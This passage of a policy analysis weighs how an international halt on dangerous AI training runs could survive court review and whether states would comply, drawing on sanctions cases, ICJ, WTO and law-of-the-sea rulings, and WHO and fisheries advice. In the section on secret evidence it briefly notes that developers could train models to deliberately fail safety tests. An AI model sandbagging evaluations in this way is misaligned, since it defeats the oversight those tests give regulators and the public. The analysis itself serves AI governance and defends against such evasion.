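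The rulings weakened the sanctions less than critics feared. None of the rulings in the Kadi, *Ahmed*, Abdelrazik, Nada and Al-Dulimi cases released money that the UN still wanted frozen. Judges delayed the effect of their rulings, other laws kept the money frozen, or the UN had already taken the person off its sanctions list. The case for defending these rulings is therefore stronger for sanctions, which can stay in force for years while lawyers repair the procedure.

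A halt leaves less room for such repairs, because State A's developer could finish the run during three months without it. The critics' worry about uniformity also carries more weight when only two or three countries host the leading developers. Chinese courts would not overrule their leadership, so only American developers could realistically hope to escape a halt through litigation. Beijing would regard a successful suit as an American exit from the agreement. Washington might fear that its own companies would obey a well-reviewed halt while nobody could check China's compliance. Abolishing review in the United States would not address either worry, since a federal court would probably insist on some review, but a fast review that both sides trust might address them.

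### Naming one developer or stopping them all

Kadi had a right to a hearing because the authorities had singled him out. Legislatures restrict whole industries without hearing every company. The US Supreme Court made this distinction under the Constitution in two cases from Denver. In 1908 it held that the city had to hear landowners before charging each of them for paving a street, because the charge depended on the facts of each plot. In 1915 it held that Colorado could raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 per cent without hearing each owner. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to very many people, they have to protect themselves through politics.

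A halt to every training run above a set amount of computation resembles the tax increase. Developers could still argue that the halt was disproportionate, but none would have a strong claim to an individual hearing about the policy. The comparison is weaker if the halt affects only four companies. They could lobby, but they would have too few votes to protect themselves the way Denver's taxpayers could, and a court might conclude that the government had chosen the threshold to catch one of them. Each company would also be entitled to dispute the facts about itself, such as whether its run had crossed the threshold.

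The trigger finding on day 30 concerns one model, so a halt to only State A's run is close to Kadi's situation. The developer being a company makes little difference, because Al Barakaat and Montana Management also won their cases.

An order against a single company is also harder to defend if others pose the same risk. In 2009 the British Treasury shut an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat, out of the London financial market because Iran could use its services to finance nuclear weapons. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013 because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to respond beforehand and could not explain why it had picked this bank when any Iranian bank posed the same danger. If a rival of State A's developer had a model with nearly identical test results and kept training, the developer's lawyers would argue that their client had been singled out in the same way. The treaty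 body would need to test comparable models promptly, or at least explain why it had not.

### Evidence that is secret or dangerous

Under the ECJ's 2013 judgment, when a government says it cannot disclose evidence, the judges see everything it relies on and decide whether the need for secrecy is real. If secrecy is not needed and the government still refuses to disclose the material, the judges ignore that material and decide on the rest. If secrecy is needed, they can give the affected person a summary, and they consider how far the person's inability to answer the evidence weakens it. In Britain, a security-cleared "special advocate" can challenge secret evidence on a client's behalf but normally cannot discuss it with the client.

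American law requires less disclosure, but still some. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a navy training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have given Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but did not have to disclose the classified evidence.

A developer is in a better position to answer the evidence than Kadi, who faced allegations based partly on intelligence about events in the 1990s. The decisive evidence against the developer is how its own model performed in a test, and the developer still has the model, so someone can run the test again. The developer could reasonably be shown the scores, the method, the amount of help the testers gave the model and the results of any failed attempts.

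The treaty body would have good reasons to withhold the exact test questions, the model's dangerous answers, and the source of the tip that led to the test. A developer that knew the questions could train its next model to fail them on purpose. Some answers, such as a workable design for a pathogen, would be dangerous in themselves. The tip might have come from an employee or an intelligence service. A few of the developer's biologists could study the dangerous answers in a secure room, with no copies leaving it. To keep the original questions secret, an independent laboratory could write new ones of the same difficulty and test the model again.

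The source of the tip hardly matters if the test supports the finding. But if there was no test and the finding rests on the informant's account, the treaty body might have to choose between revealing enough for the developer to respond and losing in court, as the Commission did in 2013.

The new test must use the version of the model from day 30. If the developer keeps the only copy, it could hand over a weakened version instead. Inspectors should record a digital fingerprint of the saved version on the day of the finding, so the laboratory can confirm it has received the same file.

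### Can the hearing come after the halt?

Kadi's case suggests that a government can act before giving the affected party a hearing if advance warning would defeat the purpose. American courts have long allowed this for dangerous goods. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could destroy, without a prior hearing, 47 barrels of poultry that its health officials had condemned as rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover the value if the poultry turned out to be sound. In 1988 the court upheld a law that let a regulator immediately suspend a bank official facing criminal charges and issue a decision up to 90 days after he requested a hearing.

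A developer cannot move a training run as fast as Kadi could have moved money, and it probably already knows that inspectors have tested its model. But it could copy the saved model to another country within hours. The stronger reason to halt training before a hearing is that training would otherwise continue while the hearing took place.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the finding is correct with probability *p*. Let *H* be the expected harm from one more day of training if it is correct, and *C* the cost of one idle day if it is not. Halting before the hearing is better if

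*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The rented chips in the earlier compensation example cost $7.2 million a day. If the finding is 90 per cent likely to be correct, halting first is worthwhile once *H* exceeds $800,000 a day. At 50 per cent the threshold is $7.2 million, and at 10 per cent it is about $65 million. For a model that might help someone cause an epidemic, *H* may exceed even $65 million, but nobody can estimate it with confidence. The calculation also omits the possibility that the developer loses its lead to a rival, which could cost it more than the chips.

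The developer's best chance in court would be an interim order, because a judge can suspend a measure within days while the case continues. A final judgment would come too late to matter, since Kadi waited almost seven years for his first. If a judge suspended the halt on day 35, the developer could finish the training run before anybody had properly examined the evidence. But judges in the EU and the United States seldom grant interim orders when the applicant stands to lose only money it could recover later, so a guaranteed right to compensation for a mistaken halt would help keep the halt in place.

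### Safeguards for a halt order

These cases suggest a review clause along the following lines:

> The Council shall send the developer the reasons for a trigger finding within 24 hours, with all the evidence it can safely disclose. It shall send State A and the Review Panel the complete evidence. The developer may ask the Review Panel to set the finding aside, but the training run shall remain halted during the review. The Review Panel shall hear the developer and have an independent laboratory repeat the decisive tests on the model version to which the finding applies. It shall decide within 21 days of the request. If it concludes that the evidence does not support the finding, or does not decide in time, the halt shall end three days later. A halt shall end after 60 days unless the Council renews it on current evidence.

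Paragraph 1 gives State A the evidence it would need to defend the halt in its own courts. The Commission lacked such evidence when it defended the freeze on Kadi's funds. If the developer asked for review on day 31, the panel would have to decide by day 52. If the finding was mistaken, the developer could resume training on day 55, and the idle chips would have cost it roughly $170 million by then.

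The default in paragraph 4 is the most debatable part. It is modelled on the Ombudsperson's procedure, under which a deadlocked committee cannot keep someone on the list. But it also gives the developer a reason to delay, so the 21 days should stop running while the developer withholds the model or its records. A more cautious draft would let the halt continue after a missed deadline and have the treaty body pay for the idle chips. That would be safer if the finding was right, but a national judge would be less willing to tolerate a halt that nobody had reviewed. The three days before a halt ends serve the same purpose as the ECJ's three months, giving the treaty body time to correct a faulty procedure or make a new finding before training resumes.

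The panel's members would need fixed terms and a budget that no government could cut during a case. A two-month delay like the one in the Ombudsperson's office would be almost three times as long as the whole review. The members should also have no financial interest in any developer, which would be hard to arrange because many of the people who understand the tests best have worked for one.

National courts would not have to accept the panel's decision as final, but they have sometimes deferred to another body that offered similar protection. In 1986 Germany's constitutional court said it would stop testing European laws against German fundamental rights as long as the European courts protected those rights to a comparable standard. The ECJ did not defer to the UN's procedures in 2008 or 2013, but the UN Ombudsperson can only make recommendations, and a listed person may never learn the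 full case against them. Courts would have much more reason to defer to a panel that could end a halt, see all the evidence and repeat the test. If a court in State A did defer, it would only have to check that the panel had followed its own rules, which a judge could do in days.

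## How states have complied with binding rulings

A halt that survives every challenge in court still depends on State A's government carrying it out. The closest available evidence of whether it would do so is how governments have treated binding rulings from the ICJ, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the tribunals that hear disputes under the Law of the Sea Convention.

### What counts as compliance

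In a 2004 study of the ICJ that many later writers build on, Colter Paulson defined compliance as accepting a judgment as final and performing its obligations reasonably and in good faith. By that definition, a state that obeys every order but denounces the judgment as void may not have complied. For a halt to AI training, only the state's conduct matters, because shutting down the chips stops the training whatever the government says about the treaty body.

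In *Patience and Perseverance*, Webb applies Paulson's definition of compliance to the ICJ's 20 final judgments over about a decade. She counts five judgments that states fully obeyed, four that they partly obeyed, four that they did not obey, and five that imposed no duty. These categories account for only 18 of the 20 judgments. Of the 13 that imposed a duty, states complied with 38 per cent if only full compliance counts, or 69 per cent if partial compliance counts too. Including the five judgments that required nothing as compliance would raise the rate to 78 per cent.

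Individual scores are just as debatable. The court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million in five yearly instalments, and Webb records full compliance based on the first payment. She scores Japan as non-compliant in the whaling case because it started a new programme, although it revoked the permits the court had named. In 2011 the court held that Greece had broken an agreement by objecting to Macedonia's admission to NATO. Webb dates Greece's compliance to February 2019, when it ratified Macedonia's membership. By then Macedonia had agreed to change its name, as Greece had wanted, so the ruling may have had little effect on Greece's decision.

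A ruling that at first seems to have failed can still succeed if the state complies later. In 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to compensate the United Kingdom for warships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel, and the two countries settled in 1992. Webb argues that fast compliance is not always desirable, because governments need time to win over parliaments and plan the details. She makes an exception for interim orders, which deal with an urgent risk. A halt is urgent in the same way, because State A cannot stop the run after day 120.

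Estimates of how often states comply can depend heavily on missing records. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) uses a survey of 467 arbitrations between states from 1794 to 1989. The survey's compiler recorded whether the loser complied for only 220 of them, and in 206 of those, or 94 per cent, it did. If the losers in all the other cases defied the award, the rate for all 467 is 44 per cent.

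### Final judgments of the ICJ

Most studies of the ICJ's final judgments report good compliance. Constanze Schulte concluded in 2004 that states had openly and wilfully disregarded a judgment only a few times, and named four cases. Aloysius Llamzon found in 2007 that almost all the court's decisions had achieved "substantial, albeit imperfect, compliance". Jones's *Why Comply* (2012) found no direct defiance after 1986, but it covered only judgments on the merits, not interim orders, and did not count problems caused by an ambiguous judgment as defiance.

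Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, think this account is too optimistic. They point out that Paulson himself found that full compliance fell from about 80 per cent of decisions between 1946 and 1987 to about 60 per cent between 1987 and 2004. Some of that decline may be due to his study ending in 2004. His problem cases included Nigeria, which had refused to hand the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon after a 2002 judgment but agreed to withdraw in 2006, after long mediation by the UN Secretary-General's office.

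Compliance also varies with how the states consented to the court's jurisdiction. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams compiled data on 92 ICJ disputes from 1947 to 2003, which Posner and Yoo sorted by type of consent. The loser complied in 12 of 14 cases when both states had agreed to submit that particular dispute, in nine of 15 when an earlier treaty gave the court jurisdiction, and in four of ten when the states had accepted its jurisdiction over legal disputes in general. Overall, losers complied in 25 of these 39 cases, or 64 per cent. The other 53 disputes were not scored, in many cases probably because there was nothing to comply with.

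Posner and Yoo conclude that tribunals work better when the disputing states control them. Helfer and Slaughter, in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, accuse them of methodological and empirical errors. The pattern may also arise because states agree to submit their easier disputes. Still, an AI agreement would resemble the middle group, because State A would have consented by treaty in advance. That group's compliance record, nine out of 15, is not reassuring, though the sample is small.

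A government's compliance may not last either. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi war crimes. Italy's parliament passed a law to block such claims, but in 2014 the Italian Constitutional Court ruled that the victims' right to a judge took priority, much as the ECJ had prioritized fundamental rights in *Kadi*. Germany sued again in 2022, and Italy set up its own fund to pay the victims.

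### *Nicaragua v. United States*

In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and in early 1984 it had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April 1984, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States no longer accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about Central America, with immediate effect. Nicaragua sued at the court three days later. The United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice of any such change, and the court held it to that promise.

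On 10 May 1984 the International Court of Justice told the United States to stop restricting access to Nicaragua's ports, in particular by laying mines. The mining had already ended and the United States did not resume it, but it continued to support the Contras. The United States withdrew from the case in January 1985 and ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction that October. In June 1986 the court held that the United States had broken international law and had to stop the violations immediately. Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year.

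American military aid ended in 1988, when the House of Representatives refused to renew it for reasons unrelated to the ruling. A new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to Washington, dropped the claim for compensation in 1991. The six-month notice period had kept the United States legally bound but had not changed its policy, so a long notice period may not make State A comply with a halt either.

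### The enforcement power nobody has used

Under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter, a state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. The Council "may, if it deems necessary", make recommendations or decide on measures. Nicaragua asked in 1986, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling for full compliance. Garay and colleagues report that the Council has never used this power.

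Enforcement by the Security Council faces obstacles besides the veto. Julia Sebutinde, an ICJ judge, writes that the Council will not step in unless the breach is serious enough to threaten international peace, and is even less likely to do so over an interim order. Article 94(2) mentions only a "judgment", so it is doubtful that it covers interim orders. The Council came closest to enforcing a judgment in 1994, when it sent observers to watch Libya withdraw from the Aouzou Strip, which the court had awarded to Chad, but both states had already agreed to the withdrawal.

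Garay and colleagues propose a way to enforce ICJ rulings without the Security Council. They argue that states owe the duty to obey the court to all other states, since the court exists to give them an alternative to war. In their view, any state may therefore respond to defiance with countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations towards the offender. No court has accepted this theory. The drafters of an AI agreement would not need it, because they could write that each party owes the duty to halt to all the others, and list what the others may do if a party does not halt.

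### Interim orders

A final judgment usually comes years after the dispute began. The ICJ can also issue interim orders, which it calls "provisional measures", on what a state must do while the case continues. Their timing is much closer to that of an order to halt AI training. The court settled in 2001 that provisional measures are binding. It issued eight such orders between August 2023 and July 2024, compared with ten in its first 50 years.

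States have obeyed these orders in about half of cases since 2001, according to an estimate by Matei Alexianu that Garay and colleagues use. Alexianu found that the rate was falling as the court took on more controversial disputes, and *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* also describes a decline. But states have filed reports on their compliance every time the court has told them to, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026).

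Myanmar's case shows how much reporting to a court can differ from obeying it. In January 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and to report regularly. Myanmar filed 12 reports, totalling almost 1,600 pages, while attacks on the Rohingya continued. The court kept the reports secret until January 2026. Under a rule in force since February, it will publish such reports as soon as possible unless a party objects and the court agrees. State A would probably file its reports on time too. They would be useful if inspectors could check them against the data centre's power use, but filing them would not mean that training had stopped.

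Pakistan obeyed an order in 2017 not to execute Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom a military court had convicted of spying (The Journal, 2024). Obeying required little sacrifice, because Pakistan could keep Jadhav in prison and lost nothing it could not regain later. A short halt to AI training is somewhat similar if the developer keeps its saved model and can resume.

Ukraine's case against Russia is the hardest test of compliance so far. Russia had justified its February 2022 invasion partly by alleging genocide in eastern Ukraine, and Ukraine argued that this false claim abused the Genocide Convention. On 16 March, the International Court of Justice voted 13 to two to order Russia to "immediately suspend" its military operations. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that Russia could not take the decision into account because it had not consented. The court did not require Russia to report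 on its compliance, which surprised Gapsa (2022), who suspects that the judges expected Russia to disobey.

Russia kept fighting after the International Court of Justice ordered it in March 2022 to suspend military operations in Ukraine. In February 2024 the court held that the Genocide Convention gave it no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim about the use of force. The order has therefore arguably lapsed, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End*. Russia had been legally bound for almost two years, but a government in its position can now hope that the duty to comply will end if it defies an interim order for long enough. An AI agreement could reduce that temptation by specifying who has jurisdiction over a training run, so that states don't have to argue about it later.

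Governments can also avoid complying by reading an ambiguous order narrowly. In May 2024 the court told Israel to "immediately halt its military offensive" in Rafah, in southern Gaza, and any other action there "which may inflict" life-threatening conditions on the Palestinians. Israel took the "which may inflict" condition to cover the offensive too, so that it had to stop only an offensive with those effects, and it continued its operation. Garay and colleagues count this as non-compliance. State A could make the same argument about an order to "halt training that may produce dangerous capabilities".

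### The World Trade Organization

Before 1995, any member of the trade system could block a ruling, including the country that had lost. Under the WTO, a panel of three experts hears a complaint, and its report becomes binding unless all the members, including the winner, agree to reject it. This has never happened. The snapback rule in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was similar, since UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

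The panel "recommends" that the loser bring its law into line with the trade rules, and other articles of the treaty make that recommendation binding. The parties must accept an adopted appeal report unconditionally. The loser must comply at once or, if that is impracticable, within a "reasonable period", which under the guideline is up to 15 months. If it still does not comply, the winner may ask to retaliate by suspending trade benefits, usually through extra tariffs. Arbitrators can set the amount, which must match the trade that the winner is losing. Members can block retaliation only by the same unanimous vote.

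WTO officials have put compliance at about 90 per cent, and outside counts for the first decade came to a little over 80 per cent. Both figures are higher than the ICJ's, but they include many states that complied late. When a complaint goes through every stage, the winner commonly waits about three years before it may retaliate, and the loser owes no compensation for the harm done up to then. The trade system can tolerate this delay because most disputes concern measures that would otherwise last for many years. Under the same rules, State A could finish its training run several times over before facing retaliation, and it would owe no compensation.

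Trade retaliation works best for members with large markets. In March 2002 President Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against them on 10 November 2003, and the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December. Antigua and Barbuda won the right in 2007 to retaliate by up to $21 million a year over American restrictions on online gambling, but was still complaining of non-compliance in the 2020s. Wealthy members can also accept retaliation instead of complying. From 1999 the European Union accepted American tariffs on $117 million of its exports a year rather than admit beef from cattle treated with growth hormones.

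The appeal stage has since become a way to avoid a binding ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The United States, which accuses the body of exceeding its powers, blocked new appointments until fewer than three members were left in December 2019. As of 2026 the body still has no members. Governments can still appeal, however, and a panel report cannot become binding while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void". Governments have done so in around 30 disputes.

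The dispute over US steel and aluminium tariffs closely resembles the problem of a halt. Donald Trump imposed the tariffs in 2018 on grounds of national security, and WTO panels ruled in December 2022 that the security exception did not cover them. The Biden administration said it would not let the WTO judge America's essential security. It kept the tariffs and appealed to the Appellate Body, which was no longer able to hear cases. Trump raised the tariffs to 50 per cent in 2025. In 2003, by contrast, the United States withdrew earlier steel tariffs less than a month after losing at the WTO, though the Appellate Body was working then and retaliation was imminent. Still, calling the later tariffs a security matter gave the government a reason to reject the ruling itself, and it could say the same about a frontier AI model.

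More than 50 members of the World Trade Organization, counting those of the European Union, have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators because the organization's Appellate Body can no longer hear them. China and Japan take part, but the United States does not. Since 2021, European Union law has also allowed the bloc to retaliate against a government that appeals to the Appellate Body anyway and refuses arbitration.

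The AI review clause set out earlier has the same weakness, because it ends the halt if the Review Panel does not decide in time. A government that blocked appointments to the panel would free its own developer from the halt without having to win its case. To prevent this, the treaty could keep panel members in office until their successors arrive, and let an outside official, such as the ICJ's president, fill a vacancy within days.

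### Law of the sea tribunals

Webb counts 15 final rulings by ITLOS or arbitrators under the Law of the Sea Convention, and finds that states complied with all but one, generally quite quickly. She suggests this is partly because many disputes were technical and concerned a single issue, such as where a boundary runs or whether a state must release a ship.

Ghana complied promptly with the ruling in the *ARA Libertad* case, where compliance was easy. In October 2012 a Ghanaian court detained the ship, an Argentine navy training vessel, at the request of an American hedge fund that held Argentine bonds in default. On 15 December ITLOS unanimously ordered Ghana to release it "forthwith and unconditionally", and it sailed on 19 December. If State A moved as fast, it would stop its training run on day 34. But Ghana's government had no interest of its own in keeping the ship, and the ruling freed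 the government from a dispute between Argentina and the fund.

Russia had more at stake over the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship that it seized in September 2013 after activists tried to climb an oil platform. Russia refused to take part in the case. On 22 November ITLOS ordered it to release the ship and the 30 people who had been on board once the Netherlands posted a bond of €3.6 million, which it did within days. The foreign activists went home at the end of December under a Russian amnesty, and the ship left the following August. Arbitrators later awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million, and in 2019 Russia settled for half of that. Webb counts the case as compliance. Russia eventually did most of what the tribunals required, but under its own laws, at its own pace and without accepting that they had authority over it.

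In November 2018 Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels and their 24 sailors near Crimea. On 25 May 2019 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia, by 19 votes to one, to release them immediately. Russia said the dispute concerned military activities, which it had excluded from the tribunal's jurisdiction. It returned the sailors in a prisoner exchange on 7 September, 105 days after the order, and the ships on 18 November, 177 days after it. Russia received 35 prisoners in the exchange, although it already had a duty to release the sailors. The order may still have helped Ukraine in the negotiations.

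The one clear failure on Webb's list is the South China Sea award of July 2016. Arbitrators held that China had no legal basis for its claim to historic rights over most of that sea, and that it had violated the Philippines' rights by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef and keeping Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. China, which had refused to take part, called the award "null and void" and kept the island. It has sometimes let Filipino fishermen back to the shoal, but in 2023 the Philippines found a 300-metre floating barrier there and sent divers to cut it. Even a binding award needs a government willing to press it, and Rodrigo Duterte, the Philippines' president from 2016 to 2022, dismissed this one as a "piece of paper" because he wanted better relations with Beijing.

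### Orders to stop something vital at once

Overall compliance rates are a poor guide to whether states would obey an order to halt AI training, because they also cover rulings on matters such as border posts, fishing licences and unpaid bills. The relevant orders are those that required a permanent member of the Security Council to immediately stop or undo something its government defended as a matter of national security. At least seven orders fit this description. The South China Sea award does not, because the tribunal declared what the law was without specifically ordering China to stop.

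| Order | What the state had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| France, June 1973 | Avoid nuclear tests that spread fallout to Australia and New Zealand | Tested in the air that summer and the next, then moved underground |
| United States, May 1984 | Stop mining Nicaragua's ports and respect its sovereignty | Did not resume the mining; kept arming the Contras |
| United States, June 1986 | Stop its attacks on Nicaragua and its support for the Contras | Increased the funding; military aid ended in 1988 |
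| Russia, April 2017 | Lift limits on the Crimean Tatars' representative body | Kept its ban; the ICJ found a breach in 2024 |
| United States, October 2018 | Remove obstacles to sending Iran medicine, food and aircraft safety parts | Said such goods were already exempt; announced the same day that it would leave the treaty on which Iran had sued |
| Russia, May 2019 | Release Ukraine's ships and sailors | Released them after 105 to 177 days |
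| Russia, March 2022 | Suspend military operations in Ukraine | Rejected the order and kept fighting |

None of these orders ended the disputed conduct within 90 days, the time left in State A's training run. The fastest result was the return of the Ukrainian sailors, and a halt that took as long would begin on day 135, two weeks after the model was finished. France stopped testing in the atmosphere about 15 months after the order against it. The ICJ then closed the case because Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted, although France had never accepted that the court could hear it.

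Seven orders are too few to give a meaningful compliance rate, and they all come from disputes bitter enough to reach court. The two oldest date from before 2001, when states could still argue that interim orders were only advisory. In most of the seven cases, the government subject to the order also disputed the court's jurisdiction, sometimes with good arguments. None of these governments had agreed beforehand to stop the activity if a defined event occurred, as State A would have done.

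State A might also have security reasons of its own to stop the run. France wanted nuclear weapons and Russia wanted to wage its war, but a government that learns on day 30 that a private company's model can design pathogens may be as frightened as its neighbours. If it mainly fears that a rival will develop the capability first, it will probably behave like the governments in the table.

That fear depends partly on what the rival does, so states are more likely to obey a halt that covers both countries and that each can verify than an order to only one of them. Retaliation is also harder to design than in a trade dispute, where the injured state can answer a tariff with a tariff. If State A kept training and State B responded by restarting its own run, there would be two dangerous models instead of one. The other parties would do better to cut off State A's supply of chips, and they would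 have to do it within days.

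## How states have responded to advisory findings

Under an advice clause, State A's government is free to decide whether the treaty body's advice is worth following. Governments have made that choice many times, about epidemics, fishing, disputed territory and the treatment of individuals.

### The World Health Organization's travel advice

The WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern after hearing from an expert committee. The International Health Regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response, according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The Director-General then issues non-binding temporary recommendations on matters such as travel.

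Under Article 43 of the regulations, a state can take stricter measures than the WHO advises if they are based on science and are no more restrictive than the reasonable alternatives. If it refuses entry to people or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. The halt-or-explain clause similarly lets a state reject advice if it explains why.

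The WHO usually advises governments against travel bans. It believes that bans do little to stop a disease and that they punish countries for reporting outbreaks, which gives other countries a reason to hide theirs.

In August 2014 the WHO declared Ebola in West Africa an emergency and advised against general travel bans. In March and April 2015, Rhymer and Speare searched government, travel and news websites for states' travel restrictions, and emailed embassies where the websites were unclear. They obtained usable information on 187 of the 196 parties. Their paper, *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2016), reports that 58 of these states, or 31 per cent, had exceeded or disregarded the advice. Of the 58, 43 banned foreigners who had recently been in an affected country, and the other 15 required a medical certificate, imposed quarantine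 or applied some other restriction. Some governments had relaxed their rules before the search, so the number may have been higher earlier.

In *Provoking Barriers*, Worsnop (2017) used newspapers and government documents to establish when each state restricted travel between March 2014 and January 2015. She counted 44 states out of 194 that did so. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since Afghanistan, for example, introduced its certificate only in February 2015. Only two of the 44 acted before the WHO declared the emergency, and almost half acted in the two weeks after the declaration. Worsnop concludes that the declaration itself alarmed governments into restricting travel, and that they faced almost no consequences for ignoring the advice that came with it.

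The same thing happened on a larger scale with COVID-19. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020 and again advised against travel restrictions. Seif Al-Abri, a senior health official in Oman, relayed this advice at a government meeting on 3 February. Half an hour after leaving, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020, *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*).

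*The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) uses a WHO database of government measures, with dates checked against official statements and news reports, to identify when each state first restricted its borders against the advice. Only 27 states, or 14 per cent, had done so before the declaration. Almost half had by 7 February, and all had by late March. New restrictions clustered in the days after the declaration and after 11 March, when the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for case numbers and media coverage.

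A larger dataset suggests that the WHO's emergency declaration was less decisive. Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year*, identified 11,431 travel measures in 2020 and found that more than 60 per cent of WHO members had adopted at least one before the declaration. Many of these were health checks or travel warnings, which the WHO did not oppose, but they show that governments were already reacting to the virus. The 2022 study also left out the European countries of the Schengen area, which stopped issuing visas in China on 29 January, before the declaration.

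Some governments that ignored the WHO's advice against travel restrictions may have been right. In February 2020 the WHO itself accepted that short restrictions might buy time early in an outbreak. According to Grépin and colleagues, the evidence now suggests that quarantine combined with testing can work if governments impose it early and on nearly all travellers.

States complied with the duty to explain little more than they followed the advice, though the duty was binding and easy to meet. By 7 February two-thirds of the countries concerned had not notified the WHO of their restrictions, Worsnop and colleagues report. The WHO can publicly name such governments but has tended not to, and it does not publish the reasons it receives. Under a halt-or-explain clause, State A might likewise let day 33 pass without halting the run or sending an explanation, especially if nobody outside the treaty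 body would find out.

Voters may never hear what an international body advised. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025), in *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*, argue that opposition parties can tell them, but highlight or play down the advice to suit their own interests. A US study cited by Grépin and colleagues found that people supported travel restrictions less once they knew the WHO's position. So publicity might help a treaty body that recommends a halt, provided a party in State A wants to use the finding against the government.

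This year's Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has been another test of the WHO's advice. The United States, by then outside the WHO, had travel bans in place by June, according to Euronews' *WHO Europe chief urges fans to enjoy World Cup* (2026).

### Catch limits and scientific advice

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific organisation, advises governments each year on how much fish their fleets can safely take from the north-east Atlantic. EU fisheries ministers then set the legal catch limits, but they are not obliged to follow this advice. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found in 2016 that ministers had set limits an average of 20 per cent above the advice between 2001 and 2015. About seven in ten limits exceeded the advice, though the excess shrank over the period.

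Fishing rates have also fallen. In 2003 EU fleets were overfishing 67.5 per cent of the assessed stocks in the north-east Atlantic and nearby waters, and the median rate of fishing was 51 per cent above the sustainable level, according to the European Commission. By 2024 the average rate was within that level, and fleets were overfishing 31 per cent of stocks. The Commission partly credits catch limits set in line with the science. These figures measure fishing rather than ministers' decisions, so better enforcement and smaller fleets may also explain some of the improvement.

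A 2013 reform reinforced the scientific advice by requiring the EU to bring fishing down to sustainable rates by 2020 at the latest. Campaigners and the Commission could then cite a binding target when ministers ignored the scientists' non-binding figure. Ministers still bargain over that figure. EUbusiness reports that after the talks on fishing limits for 2026, Denmark's fisheries minister, Jacob Jensen, said the compromise "strikes a balance" between the scientific advice, the protection of vulnerable stocks and the interests of fishers.

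Since leaving the EU, Britain has set its own catch limits or negotiated them with its neighbours. In 2026, 58 per cent of these limits exceeded ICES's advice, in line with the previous five years, according to the Blue Marine Foundation, a campaign group that cites a government assessment. That share is open to some dispute, because governments rarely set limits for the same areas that ICES assesses, according to the UK government's *Assessing the sustainability of fishing catch limits for 2026*. The share also doesn't measure how much quota ministers gave up. The UK government's *Economic outcomes of annual negotiations for UK fishing opportunities in 2026* reports that the British quota from the main negotiations fell by 18 per cent that year, at a cost of £136 million.

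Several governments can agree on an advised limit and still exceed it together, as has happened with mackerel. The EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and others fish the same stock in the north-east Atlantic. They have often agreed on a total catch that matched the advice but not on how to divide it, so each has set itself a large quota. Since 2010 their combined catches have exceeded the advice by about 40 per cent on average.

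The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea advised a mackerel catch limit of about 174,000 tonnes for 2026, 70 per cent less than the year before. The wider talks failed, and the EU set a provisional six-month limit that followed the advice, according to the European Commission (2025). Days later Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of about 299,000 tonnes, more than 70 per cent above the advice. That was 48 per cent less than the 2025 total, so they accepted roughly two-thirds of the advised cut.

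Following the advice might not be enough either. FishSec (2025) and other campaign groups complain that the advice itself is less cautious than EU law requires. A treaty body that wanted State A to listen might be tempted to soften its findings in the same way.

### Advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice

The advisory opinions that the ICJ gives UN bodies do not bind anyone, even when they find that a particular state is breaking the law. (The legal duties they describe may already bind that state for other reasons.)

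In 2002 Israel began building a barrier in and around the West Bank, which its government said would keep out suicide bombers. On 9 July 2004 the ICJ advised in its Wall opinion, by 14 votes to one, that the parts on occupied Palestinian territory were illegal and that Israel had to stop building them, take them down and pay for the damage. The UN General Assembly voted 150 to six to demand that Israel comply. Israel kept building, and most of the planned barrier now stands.

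Israel's Supreme Court ordered changes to the route of the West Bank barrier. The first ruling came nine days before the ICJ gave its opinion, so the opinion cannot explain it. In a second case, in 2005, the Israeli judges considered the opinion but did not follow it because they thought the ICJ had lacked evidence about Israel's security needs. Applying their own test, they still told the government to reconsider a section that enclosed five Palestinian villages. The government's response to the ICJ had given the villagers no relief.

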